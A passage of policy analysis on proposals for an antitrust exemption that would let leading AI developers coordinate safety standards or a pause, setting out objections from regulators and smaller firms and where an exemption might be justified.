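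Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect that the largest companies want protection from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Former enforcers Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter argue that existing law is adequate, and Kanter says it already permits genuine safety work.

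Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption. One recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. That could easily happen with AI. For example, the leading developers could agree on a test that cost $20 million and took six months, and persuade every large provider to require it. They could absorb the cost, but a new company might run out of money before it was allowed to rent enough processors.

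This objection is strongest against standards that outsiders must meet but had no part in writing, such as a shared blacklist. It is much weaker against a pause that binds only the companies that sign it, because smaller developers can keep working and may catch up. That helps competition but makes the pause less effective, which would give the leaders a reason to ask compute providers to stop the smaller companies too. An exemption could reasonably cover a short pause by the signatories after an independent finding of danger, and leave any decision to stop other developers to a public authority.
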